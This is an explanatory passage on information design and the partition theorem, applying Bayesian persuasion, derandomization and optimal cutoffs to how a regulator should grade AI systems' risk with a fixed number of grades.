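# How many grades a regulator needs to rate AI systems: the partition result in information design

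## The regulator's grading problem

Information design is the branch of economic theory that studies how a party who controls what others learn can influence their decisions without paying them or giving them orders. Kamenica and Gentzkow gave the subject its present form in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using methods close to those that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had applied to repeated games. The name came a few years later, in work by Ina Taneva, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris.

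Grading is a standard application of information design. Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, list credit ratings, hygiene scores, energy labels and school marks as cases where an expert knows far more than the available labels can convey. A regulator that tests AI systems is in the same position, since its tests may yield hundreds of measurements but it announces only pass, conditional or fail. The theory is much more useful for deciding how best to use three grades than for deciding whether three are enough.

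### States, grades and rules

The grading problem involves one regulator and one AI system. The system's true risk is the *state*. It may be a single number, say from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as dangerous as the regulator thinks possible), or a vector with one entry for each kind of risk, such as help with cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Before the test, nobody knows the state, but everyone agrees on its probability distribution, called the *prior*. A prior is *atomless* if no single value has positive probability. Under such a prior, a system's risk may well lie between 0.41 and 0.42, but the probability that it equals exactly 0.41 is zero.

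The regulator announces one of K *grades*, which economists call signals or messages. Here K is three. A *grading rule* assigns each state either a grade or a probability for each grade. The regulator is the *sender*. The *receivers* are those who see the grade and act on it: a company deciding whether to deploy the system, an insurer, another agency, the public. They never see the state.

In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) have the sender pick a rule and bind itself to it before the state takes its value. The receivers then get their message and act, and the payoffs follow. Economists call the binding step *commitment*. A regulator with commitment cannot change its grading rule after seeing an awkward result.

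Suppose risk is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the regulator passes every system below 0.3, fails every system above 0.7 and gives the rest a conditional grade. A deployer who sees a pass now expects a risk of 0.15. After a conditional grade the expected risk is 0.5, and after a fail it is 0.85. The deployer gets these numbers from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write μ₀(ω) for the prior density at state ω and π_k(ω) for the chance that a system in state ω receives grade k. The deployer's revised density after grade k is then

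$$\mu(\omega \mid k)=\frac{\pi_k(\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{\int \pi_k(\omega')\,\mu_0(\omega')\,d\omega'}.$$

The same notation can distinguish two kinds of rule defined in *Optimal Transport of Information* (Malamud, Cieslak and Schrimpf, 2021). If every π_k(ω) is either 0 or 1, except on a set of states with total probability zero, the rule is a *partition*. It divides the states into K sets, called *pools*, and gives each pool one grade. If some π_k(ω) lie strictly between 0 and 1, the rule is *randomised*, and two systems with identical risk can get different grades. Suppose the regulator in the example also passes a quarter of the middle band by lottery. The share of systems that pass rises from 30% to 40%, and the expected risk of a system that passes rises from 0.15 to about 0.24. Deployers who know the rule take this higher risk into account when they see a pass.

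When the expected risks are weighted by how often each grade occurs, they always average to the risk under the prior. In the original example, that average is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this property Bayes plausibility and prove that it is the only restriction Bayesian reasoning places on the beliefs a sender can produce. The regulator can therefore choose how deployers' beliefs spread around the average, but it cannot make deployers more optimistic on average.

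The regulator's gain from spreading out the receivers' beliefs depends on its *value function*, which is its payoff as a function of what they believe after seeing the grade. Often only the expected state matters. In the wider case of *moment persuasion*, receivers act on the expected values of several functions of the state, such as cyber risk and biological risk. If deployers spent on safeguards in strict proportion to expected risk, a regulator that wanted more spending could not use grades to get it, because average spending would be the same under every grading rule. Grades can change average spending only if the graph of spending against expected risk bends or jumps somewhere.

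Commitment is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow think it a reasonable approximation where an institution publishes a procedure and applies it many times. Their examples include a school that adopts a coarse grading policy and an agency that scores hospitals. The regulator need not know a system's quality to commit to a rule. Bergemann and Morris compare the sender to a doctor who does not know the patient's condition but can still choose a test whose result depends on it. Receivers do have to know the rule to apply Bayes' formula, and it may not be public. The US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier AI models in August 2026 and had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*. It later declined to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's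 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The example that made the theory famous has two states instead of a continuum. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, who is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge knows this probability and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must by law report the outcome in full. The investigation he chooses is the grading rule, and the outcome, "guilty" or "innocent", is the grade.

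With no investigation the judge always acquits, because 0.3 is below one half. An investigation that always uncovers the truth leads to conviction 30% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor can double that rate with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the judge sees 60 "guilty" reports, 30 of them for innocent defendants. The judge knows that exactly half of the reports are correct and convicts all 60 defendants. The other 40 are certainly innocent.

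The judge knows how the investigation works, and each conviction is the best decision she can make on the evidence, so she has not been deceived. The prosecutor can't raise his conviction rate any further. If he arranged for "guilty" to be reported for half the innocent defendants, only 30 of the 65 "guilty" reports would be correct, or 46%, and the judge would acquit everybody. His value function is a step, equal to 0 for any belief below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. A straight line from value 0 at belief 0 to value 1 at belief 0.5 has height 0.6 at the prior of 0.3, which is his conviction rate. This line is part of the lowest concave function that lies on or above the value function. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, when the number of grades is unlimited, the height of that function at the prior is the sender's best payoff in general.

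Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, separate the effects of commitment and randomization in this example. Without commitment, the judge ignores the prosecutor and convicts no one. If the prosecutor can commit but is barred from randomizing, the best he can do is reveal the truth, which gives a conviction rate of 30%. Letting him randomize among innocent defendants produces the remaining convictions.

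Suppose an AI regulator wants systems to be adopted, 30% of systems are safe, and deployers adopt any system that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The regulator is then in the prosecutor's position, except that the risk of AI systems varies continuously. Let risk again be uniform between 0 and 1, and count a system as safe if its risk is below 0.3. The regulator can pass every system with risk below 0.6 and fail the rest. Half of the passing systems are safe, so deployers adopt all of them, and adoption reaches 60% without a lottery. The prosecutor needed a lottery only because all innocent defendants in the model were identical, which left him no other way to treat some of them differently. The regulator still needs to commit to its grading rule. Otherwise it would prefer to pass a system with risk 0.7 too, and deployers who expected this would ignore its grades.

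### Chance, number and lines

Anyone who writes a grading rule has to decide whether to assign grades partly at random, how many grades to use, and where to draw the lines between them. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

The partition theorem of Malamud and colleagues addresses only whether a regulator needs to assign grades at random. For a fixed number of grades, and under conditions on the prior and the payoffs, some optimal rule is a partition, which gives each system one grade with certainty. This is useful because random grading is awkward for public bodies. In *Explainable Information Design*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) consider a seller's rule that recommends a bad product 43% of the time and find it unclear how anyone could credibly commit to that in practice.

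But the theorem holds for any K, including K = 1. With a single grade, the best rule is a partition only because every system receives the same grade, which tells the receiver nothing. So the fact that the best rule doesn't use chance is no evidence that there are enough grades. The way to judge that is by the *coarseness loss*, the payoff the sender forgoes by having only K grades instead of an unlimited number. Aybas and Turkel study how a sender's payoff changes with the number of messages, but they assume regulation or convention has already fixed that number, and they call its design "an interesting but separate problem". In Kamenica and Gentzkow's original model, a sender never needs more grades than there are states, or more than the receiver has actions. Two grades are therefore enough for a deployer that can only adopt or decline. If the deployer can adjust its safeguards continuously,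 and risk is continuous too, the model sets no such limit.

A partition can give the same grade to separate ranges of scores, although most people picture bands with cutoffs between them, which is an *interval partition*. Chen and colleagues give the example of a school whose students' averages are uniform between 0 and 100. A top firm hires anyone whose expected average, given the grade, is at least 80, and a lesser firm hires from 40 upwards. The school earns 1 for each student placed at the top firm, 0.9 for each placed at the lesser firm and nothing otherwise. Its best rule gives an A to students above 77.5 or below 2.5, and a B to everyone in between. The expected average is then exactly 80 for an A and exactly 40 for a B, and the school earns 0.925 per student. The rule involves no randomness, yet the weakest students share a grade with the strongest. Chen and colleagues do not expect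 any school to adopt such a scheme, and a plain cutoff at 80 would earn the school only slightly less, at 0.92.

Restricting the sender to cutoffs can lose more than this. In another of their examples, adapted from earlier work by Itai Arieli and others, the state is uniform between 0 and 1, and the sender earns 1 if the receiver's expected state is exactly 1/3 or exactly 2/3, and otherwise nothing. A lottery that assigns the high grade with probability equal to the state always achieves this. So does a partition that assigns the low grade to states between 1/12 and 7/12 and the high grade to the rest, so the sender doesn't need chance. Cutoffs can achieve at most 2/3 of the payoff. Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *No Extra Signals Needed*, prove that under a uniform prior with three or more grades, the best set of cutoffs always keeps at least two thirds of what the best unrestricted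 rule earns with the same number of grades. With two grades the guarantee falls to one half. These are worst cases over every possible payoff, and the payoffs that produce them are peculiar.

A regulator that has decided to use bands must still choose how wide to make each one. In *Coarse Information Design*, Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2023) ask where on the scale the bands should be narrowest, and they too take the number of grades as given.

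### What the regulator wants

All three answers depend on the regulator's aims. If it shares the receivers' aims, it only wants them to be well informed. But it may want a particular outcome, such as faster adoption or more caution than the receivers would choose.

Lyu and colleagues treat aims as sufficiently aligned when more information always makes the sender strictly better off, which in their model means that the value function is convex. With unlimited grades, such a regulator would reveal everything. It gives different systems the same grade only because its grades are limited. Randomizing grades doesn't help, and on a one-dimensional scale its best rule is to divide the scale into bands. More grades are always better. For example, suppose deployers match their safeguards to expected risk, and both they and the regulator lose the square of any mismatch. In the uniform example, the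 conditional band runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and the average squared error inside it is about 0.013. Splitting the band at 0.5 reduces the error to about 0.003.

When a regulator's aims differ from the deployers', it may pool systems that it could easily have told apart. In the earlier example, deployers adopt only if a system has at least an even chance of being safe. A regulator that wants adoption passes everything below 0.6 and gains nothing from a third grade. If it had to split the passing pool at 0.3, adoption would drop from 60% to 30%. With the same systems, prior and deployers, a regulator that wanted as little adoption as possible would do best to announce nothing, because deployers who know only the prior adopt nothing. One that shared the deployers' aims would use two grades, with the line at 0.3.

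Bank supervision offers a precedent. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) models a regulator that knows how well each bank would survive a crisis. Publishing the results can destroy the banks' opportunities to share risk with one another, but in some cases they will not share risk until the regulator discloses something. Depending on the circumstances, the best policy in the model is full disclosure, no disclosure, a single cutoff, several cutoffs, or a rule that does not follow the order of the banks' strength. Supervisors have also chosen different policies. According to Inostroza's *Persuading Multiple Audiences*, the US Federal Reserve combined detailed stress-test data with a pass or fail grade. The European Central Bank decided in 2016 to give banks no grades, to avoid stigmatising them.

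## The theorem: with a fixed number of grades, the best rule is a partition

When Luis Rayo and Ilya Segal studied in 2010 how a seller should describe its products, they let the seller randomise its messages because this made the problem tractable. They believed that chance would become unnecessary if products varied continuously, but thought that case much harder to analyse. Malamud and Schrimpf (2022), in *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction*, recount this conjecture and confirm it. The version for a fixed number of grades is Theorem 8 of Malamud and colleagues, which has two parts:

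- For any K, there is always a best K-grade rule that is a partition.
- If the payoffs are also real analytic and in generic position (two conditions explained below), every best K-grade rule is a partition.

Under the first part, a regulator loses nothing by giving up lotteries. Under the second, it loses something by using one.

### What the theorem assumes

The state is a list of numbers, one for each kind of risk, and its prior has a density that is positive everywhere on the state space. A density rules out atoms, so two systems have zero probability of sharing exactly the same risks. It also rules out some priors without atoms. For example, if there were two risks that always rose and fell in fixed proportion, the state would always lie on a line in the plane. The prior would then have no density in two dimensions, even if no single state had positive probability.

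Each receiver chooses a number or a list of numbers, such as its spending on safeguards. Its payoff is a smooth function of its action with a single peak, and it falls without limit as the action becomes extreme. Write G(a, ω) for the receivers' marginal payoffs, meaning what each would gain from raising its action slightly when the state is ω and the actions are a. After grade k, the receivers choose the actions a_k at which this gain is zero on average:

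$$E[\,G(a_k,\omega)\mid k\,]=0.$$

Malamud and colleagues assume that marginal payoffs fall as actions rise, at a rate between two positive bounds. Every grading rule then produces exactly one response, even when receivers care about each other's actions, and small changes to the rule change that response smoothly. In the simplest case, G = ω − a, and a deployer sets its safeguards, a, equal to the expected risk.

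The sender's payoff W(a, ω) depends on the actions and the state. It must be smooth in the actions, and neither it nor its slope may grow so fast that expected payoffs become infinite.

These assumptions exclude a deployer that can only adopt or decline, because its response jumps when expected risk crosses a threshold. The theorem as Malamud and colleagues state it therefore does not cover the most familiar use of a pass mark, although a different proof extends the result to this case.

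The claim that every best rule is a partition needs the two further conditions. First, W and G must be *real analytic* in the state, which means that near any point each equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real analytic, but a payoff that is flat up to some level of risk and then rises is not. Second, W and G must be in *generic position*, which means that for any two different sets of actions a and ã, the difference W(a, ω) − W(ã, ω), as a function of the state, is not a weighted sum of the marginal payoffs at a and at ã. Payoffs that break this second condition are rare in a technical sense, but they include some of the most commonly used ones.

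### A proof by small changes

When the number of grades is fixed, Malamud and colleagues take a supposed best rule and test it with small changes. They cannot use the concave function that gives the prosecutor's best payoff, because the set of K-grade rules is not convex. As Malamud and Schrimpf explain, an average of two K-grade rules can need 2K grades.

A best rule exists because the set of grading rules is compact and the sender's payoff varies continuously over it. Suppose this best rule uses chance. Then there are two grades, k and l, and a set I of states, with positive probability, such that every state in I can receive either grade. The sender could slightly raise the chance of grade k for some of these states and lower the chance of grade l by the same amount, or do the opposite, because both chances lie strictly between 0 and 1.

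The change has two effects. The states that move from l to k now meet the actions a_k instead of a_l. The receivers also adjust both sets of actions a little, since each grade now stands for a slightly different mix of states. Together, the two effects of moving state ω from l to k change the sender's payoff at the rate S_k(ω) − S_l(ω), where

$$S_k(\omega)=W(a_k,\omega)-x_k^{\top}G(a_k,\omega),\qquad x_k^{\top}=E[D_aW(a_k,\omega)\mid k]\;E[D_aG(a_k,\omega)\mid k]^{-1}.$$

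D_a stands for the slope with respect to the actions, and the term with x_k is what the sender gains or loses when the receivers adjust. If S_k and S_l differed on part of I, the sender would gain by moving each state there to whichever of k and l had the larger S. A best rule leaves no such gain, so S_k and S_l must be equal at almost every state in I.

On a connected state space, an analytic function that is zero on a set of positive probability is zero everywhere, so the equality of S_k and S_l on I extends to every state. W(a_k, ω) − W(a_l, ω) would then be a weighted sum of marginal payoffs, which is impossible in generic position unless a_k and a_l are the same. Malamud and colleagues exclude that case at the start by treating two grades that lead to the same actions as one grade, so no best rule assigns grades by chance.

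Suppose risk is uniform between 0 and 1, and the regulator and the deployer both lose the squared difference between safeguards and risk. If the regulator passes systems below 0.4, fails those above 0.6 and tosses a fair coin for the rest, expected risk is 0.26 after a pass and 0.74 after a fail. Here x_k is zero, and S_k is minus the squared distance between the system's risk and the expected risk for grade k. For a system with risk 0.42, the loss is about 0.026 after a pass and 0.102 after a fail, so the regulator should pass it instead of tossing a coin. The two losses are equal only at a risk of 0.5. Replacing the coin with a cutoff at 0.5 lowers the average loss from about 0.026 to about 0.021.

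These payoffs are not in generic position, but the argument still works because S_k and S_l are equal at only one state, which has probability zero. Generic position also fails whenever receivers act on the expected state and the sender's payoff depends only on their action, which is the standard case in this literature. In that case, S_k is the tangent line to the value function at a_k, and a best rule can use chance only if the same line is tangent to the graph at both a_k and a_l.

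This can happen. Take the value function

$$W(a)=-\left(a-\tfrac13\right)^2\left(a-\tfrac23\right)^2,$$

which is a smooth version of the earlier example in which the sender wants the expected state to be 1/3 or 2/3. The lottery and the partition described there both earn the highest possible payoff, 0. The payoffs are polynomials, yet one of the best rules uses chance. Malamud and Schrimpf call the absence of such double tangents the unique tangent hyperplane property. Strictly convex value functions have it, so a regulator whose aims are aligned with the receivers' does strictly worse with a lottery.

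When payoffs are not analytic, Malamud and colleagues approximate them with analytic payoffs, for which the best rules are partitions, and then take the limit as the approximation improves. They describe this step in one sentence, but it needs more justification, because a limit of partitions need not be a partition. For example, if a rule passes and fails systems on alternate strips of the scale, it approaches a coin toss for every system as the strips get narrower. An older theorem provides the missing justification.

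### Replacing chance with a finer split

In the previous section's example, the regulator passes systems with risk below 0.3 and, by lottery, a quarter of those between 0.3 and 0.7. It could replace the lottery by passing every system between 0.45 and 0.55, which make up a quarter of that band and have the same average risk as the whole band. The pass rate and the expected risk for each grade would stay the same, so a deployer that acts on expected risk would have no reason to behave differently. If deployers also cared about the expected square of the risk, the regulator could match that as well by replacing this block with two strips, each 0.05 wide and centred about 0.115 on either side of 0.5.

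The statisticians Aryeh Dvoretzky, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1951 that this works for any finite list of averages. Their theorem, as Dai and Feinberg (2011), in *Extension of Lyapunov's Convexity Theorem to Subranges*, state it, concerns measures, which assign a size to each set of states and, like a prior, can be atomless. Given a finite list of atomless measures and any randomised rule π₁, …, π_K, there is a partition π₁*, …, π_K* such that

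$$\int \pi_k^*\,d\nu=\int \pi_k\,d\nu$$

for every grade k and every measure ν on the list.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2017) note in *On a generalization of the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem* that the proof rests on Lyapunov's convexity theorem of 1940. Each possible set of states has a size under every measure on the list, and these sizes form a vector. Lyapunov showed that the collection of all these vectors is convex if the measures are atomless. With two grades, tossing a fair coin for every system gives the pass grade half of each measure. That is the midpoint between passing nothing and passing everything, so by convexity some definite set of states has exactly half of each measure.

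To prove the existence half of the partition theorem, let a₁, …, a_K be the actions that follow the grades of a best rule, which may use chance. The list contains the prior and the prior weighted by each marginal payoff G(a_k, ω) and by each sender payoff W(a_k, ω). A partition with the same integrals as this rule awards each grade equally often. The receivers' average marginal payoff at a_k is still zero and only one response is possible, so they still choose a_k. The sender's expected payoff is also the same, so the partition is a best rule too.

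This argument requires only an atomless prior, not analytic functions. It cannot show that randomizing ever does harm, but the argument of Malamud and colleagues can. It also applies to any rule, so it turns a poor three-grade rule into an equally poor partition with three pools. Removing the randomness therefore recovers none of the coarseness loss.

This second proof uses smoothness only to reduce a choice among infinitely many actions to a few equations. A receiver with finitely many actions compares its expected payoff from each, so it is enough to list the prior, the prior weighted by the receiver's payoff from each action, and the prior weighted by the sender's payoff from each action. For a deployer that can adopt or decline, this makes five measures. The new partition preserves every comparison, so the same action is still best after each grade, even if the deployer's response jumps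 at a threshold.

Malamud and colleagues call the smoothness of the payoffs and responses crucial, and they cite classic examples where, without it, randomizing is optimal. But when the state is atomless, a jump in the receiver's response does not make randomizing necessary. The need to randomize in the prosecutor example comes from having only two states, and Zeng uses that example in *Derandomization of Persuasion Mechanisms* to show how the result can fail when the state has atoms.

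The number of grades matters little to this argument as long as the grades can be listed one by one. Dai and Feinberg credit D. A. Edwards with extending the 1951 theorem to a countably infinite set of outcomes, and they cite an example by Peter Loeb and Yeneng Sun in which the theorem fails for a continuum. When grades and actions are both unlimited, whether chance can improve on the best rule without it depends on further conditions. Malamud and Schrimpf prove that there is still a best rule that doesn't use chance if payoffs are smooth enough. Kamenica and Lin cite a case, due to Anton Kolotilin and others, in which a sender with commitment does better by using chance even though the prior is atomless.

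### Receivers with private information

Deployers may differ in ways the regulator cannot see, such as how much safety they need. In Zeng's model, each of several receivers can report such a private type to the sender, which then chooses a grading rule based on the reports. With finitely many types, applying the 1951 theorem once for each combination of reports is enough. This does not work with infinitely many types, because each type may weigh the states differently and so add measures to the list, and Lyapunov's theorem fails for infinite lists. Removing chance separately for each report can also produce a collection of rules so irregular that expected payoffs are undefined.

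Zeng avoids both problems by restricting the payoffs. A payoff is *pseudo-separable* if it is a finite sum of terms, each a function of the state and the actions times a function of the types and the actions. A deployer that gains ω − t from adopting a system, where ω is the system's safety and t is the deployer's private minimum, has such a payoff. However many values t can take, a pass grade matters only through how often the regulator awards it and how safe the passing systems are on average, so the list of measures is finite again. Zeng proves that every randomised scheme has a deterministic counterpart with the same equilibria and the same payoffs for everyone if all payoffs are pseudo-separable, the state is atomless and independent of the types, and there are finitely many actions and messages.

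This result makes best schemes easier to find. In Zeng's application, ω is uniform between 0 and 1, the private minimum t has density 20t³(1 − t), and the sender earns ω whenever the receiver adopts. Under the best scheme, the sender tells deployers whose minimum is at most 0.75 whether the system meets it. The sender tells deployers whose minimum is between 0.75 and 0.87 only whether safety exceeds 0.75, and advises the rest to decline. The sender earns 0.2644, compared with 0.2619 from revealing everything and 0.094 from revealing nothing.

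Without pseudo-separability, a rule that uses chance may have no counterpart without it. In one of Zeng's examples, the receiver guesses whether the state is above or below its private threshold. The state and the threshold are both uniform between 0 and 1. The sender's message indicates whether the state is above 0.5 and is right 80% of the time. To keep every receiver type's payoff unchanged, a rule without chance would in effect have to reproduce the frequency of each message above every possible threshold, and only an 80–20 lottery at each state can do that. The example does not show that a sender would ever want to use such a scheme.

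Independence matters too, because a lottery can coordinate receivers as well as hide information from them. In Zeng's example, two receivers both know the state, and each chooses between two actions. A sender who wants to maximize the total payoff draws the recommended actions by lottery and gives them privately, so neither receiver learns what the other was told. The total is then 9.6 times the state, while no equilibrium without the lottery gives more than 9 times the state.

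Mechanism design, the theory of auctions and similar procedures, has a parallel result. Chen, He and colleagues (2019), in *Equivalence of Stochastic and Deterministic Mechanisms*, show that every randomised mechanism that gives participants no reason to lie has an equivalent deterministic mechanism, provided that participants' types are atomless and independent and there are finitely many alternatives.

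### When scores come in steps

Let the state be a system's safety, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Deployers adopt a passing system if its expected safety is at least 0.72, and the regulator wants as much adoption as possible. If the regulator passes every system above 0.44, passing systems have an average safety of 0.72 and 56% of systems pass. No rule can do better, even one that passes some systems at random, because any group that makes up a share p of all systems has an average safety of at most 1 − p/2, which falls below 0.72 once p exceeds 56%. Real tests may report only a few distinct scores, however, and chance then becomes useful.

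Now suppose that safety takes only the ten values 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, each equally likely. The top five average 0.75, so deployers would adopt systems with those values. Adding all the systems at 0.45 lowers the average to 0.70, and deployers would adopt none of them. So a regulator that doesn't randomize can pass at most 50% of systems. If it also passes each system at 0.45 with probability 5/9, the passing systems average exactly 0.72, and 55.6% of all systems pass.

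| Number of equally likely scores | Best pass rate without chance | Best pass rate with chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 55.6% |
| 20 | 55% | 55.9% |
| 100 | 56% | 56% |
| Continuum | 56% | 56% |

The regulator needs a lottery only for systems with the score at the margin, so in this example a lottery can add at most the share of systems with that score. A regulator that dislikes lotteries can get most of the benefit by measuring more finely.

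### Commitment, chance and fairness

The same example helps explain a result that seems at first to contradict the partition theorem. Kamenica and Lin find that, with finitely many states and actions, commitment makes a sender strictly better off exactly when a sender with commitment would gain from randomising. This holds for all payoffs except a set of measure zero.

One direction of the argument resembles the proof by small changes. Suppose that a partition is the best rule. For generic payoffs, the receiver strictly prefers its chosen action after each grade, so a small change in its beliefs does not change its action. If in some state the sender preferred the action that follows a different grade, it could assign that grade in that state with a tiny probability. The receiver would still respond to each grade in the same way and the sender would gain, so the partition would not be the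 best rule. The sender therefore prefers the assigned grade in every state and would follow the rule without commitment.

For the other direction, suppose that a sender without commitment can do as well as one with it. Generically, the sender strictly ranks the actions in each state, so it would never mix between grades that lead to different actions. Kamenica and Lin also show that, generically, the receiver does not mix between actions in a best outcome. The sender can therefore reach the same payoff with a partition.

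The ten-score example fits this result. Without commitment, deployers would again ignore the regulator's grades and adopt nothing. Commitment raises adoption from zero to 50% without randomisation and to 55.6% with it, so both are valuable. With a continuous state, commitment raises adoption from zero to 56%, and randomisation adds nothing. The equivalence fails because deployers no longer strictly prefer to adopt. In the ten-score case, the top five systems average 0.75, which leaves slack above 0.72 that the regulator can use by randomising. With a continuous state, the regulator uses up the slack by lowering the cutoff until deployers are exactly indifferent. Kamenica and Lin note that under an atomless prior with finitely many actions, randomisation is never valuable, although commitment can be.

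The finite and continuous results are closer than they look, because the equivalence concerns only whether the two values are zero. Kamenica and Lin show that commitment can be worth a great deal when chance is worth almost nothing, and vice versa. As the scores in the adoption example become finer, the value of chance shrinks towards zero while the value of commitment stays at around 56 percentage points. With two actions and many states, commitment and chance are both valuable for about three quarters of all possible payoffs, but this share does not measure how much a regulator would lose by avoiding lotteries.

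Kamenica and Lin apply their result to school grades. They call a grading scheme fair if students who are identical in every respect that matters to the school and the employer get the same grade. An unfair scheme can reproduce any lottery without actual randomization by letting grades depend on irrelevant attributes. In the ten-score example, the regulator could use the last digits of application numbers to decide which systems at 0.45 pass. Kamenica and Lin conclude that a school that benefits from committing to a grading policy, such as a fixed distribution of grades or a cap on the average, would ideally grade unfairly. This conclusion doesn't hold when the state is continuous, because the regulator with the cutoff at 0.44 needs commitment but gives identical systems the same grade.

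The clearest advantage of a rule without chance is that it treats identical systems equally, so a developer whose system fails can't complain that an identical one passed. But a partition can still treat nearly identical systems differently. The rule that replaces the lottery by passing systems with risks between 0.45 and 0.55 even gives a worse grade to a safer system with a risk of 0.40.

A rule that doesn't use chance is also easier to check. Malamud and Schrimpf quote Kamenica and two co-authors: "A commitment to randomized messages is difficult to verify and enforce." Suppose the regulator has promised to pass systems at 0.45 with probability 5/9, and an auditor finds that it passed 14 out of 20 of them. A regulator that kept this promise would pass at least that many about one time in seven, so the auditor can't tell whether the regulator has been lenient. If the announced rule is instead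 a cutoff at 0.44, a single passing system with a measured safety of 0.40 proves that the regulator broke the rule.

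## Where the lines between grades should run

The partition theorem leaves open what the pools look like. They may be plain bands or, as the last section showed, sets that give a safer system a worse grade. The best kind depends on the regulator's value function and the prior.

### The price of a place in a pool

Theorem 9 of Malamud and colleagues locates the boundaries using S_k(ω) = W(a_k, ω) − x_k·G(a_k, ω), the quantity from their proof by small changes. In any best partition, each state belongs to the grade with the highest S_k(ω). On the boundary between grades k and l, S_k(ω) = S_l(ω), so the regulator does equally well giving a system there either grade.

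The first term, W(a_k, ω), is the regulator's direct payoff when receivers respond to a system in state ω with the actions a_k. The second term accounts for the other systems with the same grade. G(a_k, ω) measures how strongly this one system pulls the receivers' actions up or down, and x_k measures how much each unit of pull changes the regulator's payoff on average. Formally, x_k is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint that receivers choose their own actions. If a small change in those actions would make no difference to the regulator on average, x_k is zero and only the direct payoff counts.

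Suppose a deployer sets its safeguards equal to expected risk, while the regulator wants them at 1.5 times the true risk and loses the square of any gap. Risk is uniform between 0 and 1. With two grades and a line at 0.5, safeguards are 0.25 after the low-risk grade and 0.75 after the high-risk grade. A system with risk 0.4 should get the low-risk grade, even though the regulator wants safeguards of 0.6 for it, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25. The high-risk grade would cut the regulator's loss on that system from about 0.12 to 0.02, but it would also lower the average risk in the high-risk pool, so deployers would reduce safeguards for every system there. That reduction would add 0.26 to the regulator's loss. Putting the system in the low-risk pool instead raises safeguards there, which lowers the loss by 0.04. When the regulator counts both effects, the line stays at 0.5.

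With squared losses of this kind, Lyu and colleagues find that the regulator's wish for extra safeguards does not affect where it should draw the lines if it can commit. Without commitment, it would consider only the direct payoff. In the example, the line would then fall to 0.25, the only point where the regulator is indifferent between the two responses deployers would make.

### Several kinds of risk

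The boundaries are straight when receivers act on the expected state and the regulator's payoff depends only on their actions. S_k is then the plane tangent to the value function at the pool's average,

$$S_k(\omega)=W(a_k)+\nabla W(a_k)\cdot(\omega-a_k).$$

Two such planes cross along a straight line, and each pool consists of the states where its plane is the highest. With two kinds of risk, the pools are therefore convex polygons, so if two systems pass, any system whose risks are a weighted average of theirs also passes.

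Suppose cyber risk and biological risk are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the regulator has two grades. It wants deployers to match their safeguards to both risks, and its loss is the sum of the two squared errors. The best boundary must then be the perpendicular bisector of the line joining the two pools' averages. A line at a cyber risk of 0.5 meets this condition, and so does the diagonal where the two risks add up to 1, but the average loss is 0.104 with the first and 0.111 with the second. The condition in Theorem 9 is therefore necessary for a partition to be the best one, but not sufficient.

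The diagonal becomes the best boundary if the regulator's payoff is the product of the two safeguards, perhaps because each kind is worth more when the other is strong. The regulator's expected payoff is then 0.278, compared with 0.25 for a line on cyber risk alone, which is no better than announcing nothing. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (Wang, 2026) shows that, with the same payoff and prior but unlimited grades, the regulator does best by revealing only the sum of the two numbers.

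The polygon result needs an exception that Malamud and colleagues do not state. If a single plane is tangent to the value function at two pools' averages, the condition no longer separates the two pools, and they need not be convex. The earlier example with targets at 1/3 and 2/3 is such a case.

The exception does not matter for a regulator that always benefits from more information. Kleiner, Moldovanu and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Extreme Points of Fusions* that for any rule with K grades, there is a partition into at most K convex pools that is at least as informative about the expected state, and strictly more informative unless the original rule was already such a partition. They also show that pools bounded by tangent planes form a *power diagram*. Each grade has a reference point and a weight, and a system gets the grade for which its squared distance to the reference point,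 minus the weight, is smallest. With three grades and two kinds of risk, the regulator needs only nine numbers to define the rule (two coordinates and a weight for each grade), however finely the tests measure.

If receivers care about some function of the state rather than the state itself, the pools are convex in the value of that function but may consist of several separate pieces on the original scale. Suppose the state is the share of requests that a system refuses, and deployers care only about how far that share is from an ideal of one half. A sensible two-grade rule gives one grade to systems near the middle of the scale and the other to systems that refuse too much or too little.

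### Cutoffs on a single scale

Suppose that the scale is one-dimensional and the value function convex, so that bands are best. Write u for the value function, f for the prior density, s_k for the cutoffs and x_k for the expected risk in band k. Lyu and colleagues prove that the best bands satisfy

$$x_k=\frac{\int_{s_{k-1}}^{s_k}\omega f(\omega)\,d\omega}{\int_{s_{k-1}}^{s_k}f(\omega)\,d\omega},\qquad s_k=\frac{\int_{x_k}^{x_{k+1}}t\,u''(t)\,dt}{\int_{x_k}^{x_{k+1}}u''(t)\,dt}.$$

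The first equation is Bayes' rule, under which a grade means the average risk of the systems that receive it. The second reverses the roles, so that each cutoff is an average over the range between the meanings of the two neighbouring grades, weighted by the curvature of the value function, u″, instead of the prior. Lyu and colleagues call this property *dual expectations*. The second equation restates the boundary condition that the tangent lines at x_k and x_{k+1} must meet at s_k.

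Take a uniform prior, two grades and u(x) = x³. A cutoff at s gives x₁ = s/2 and x₂ = (1 + s)/2, and the curvature is 6t. The second equation becomes

$$s=\frac{2(x_2^3-x_1^3)}{3(x_2^2-x_1^2)}=\frac{3s^2+3s+1}{3(1+2s)},$$

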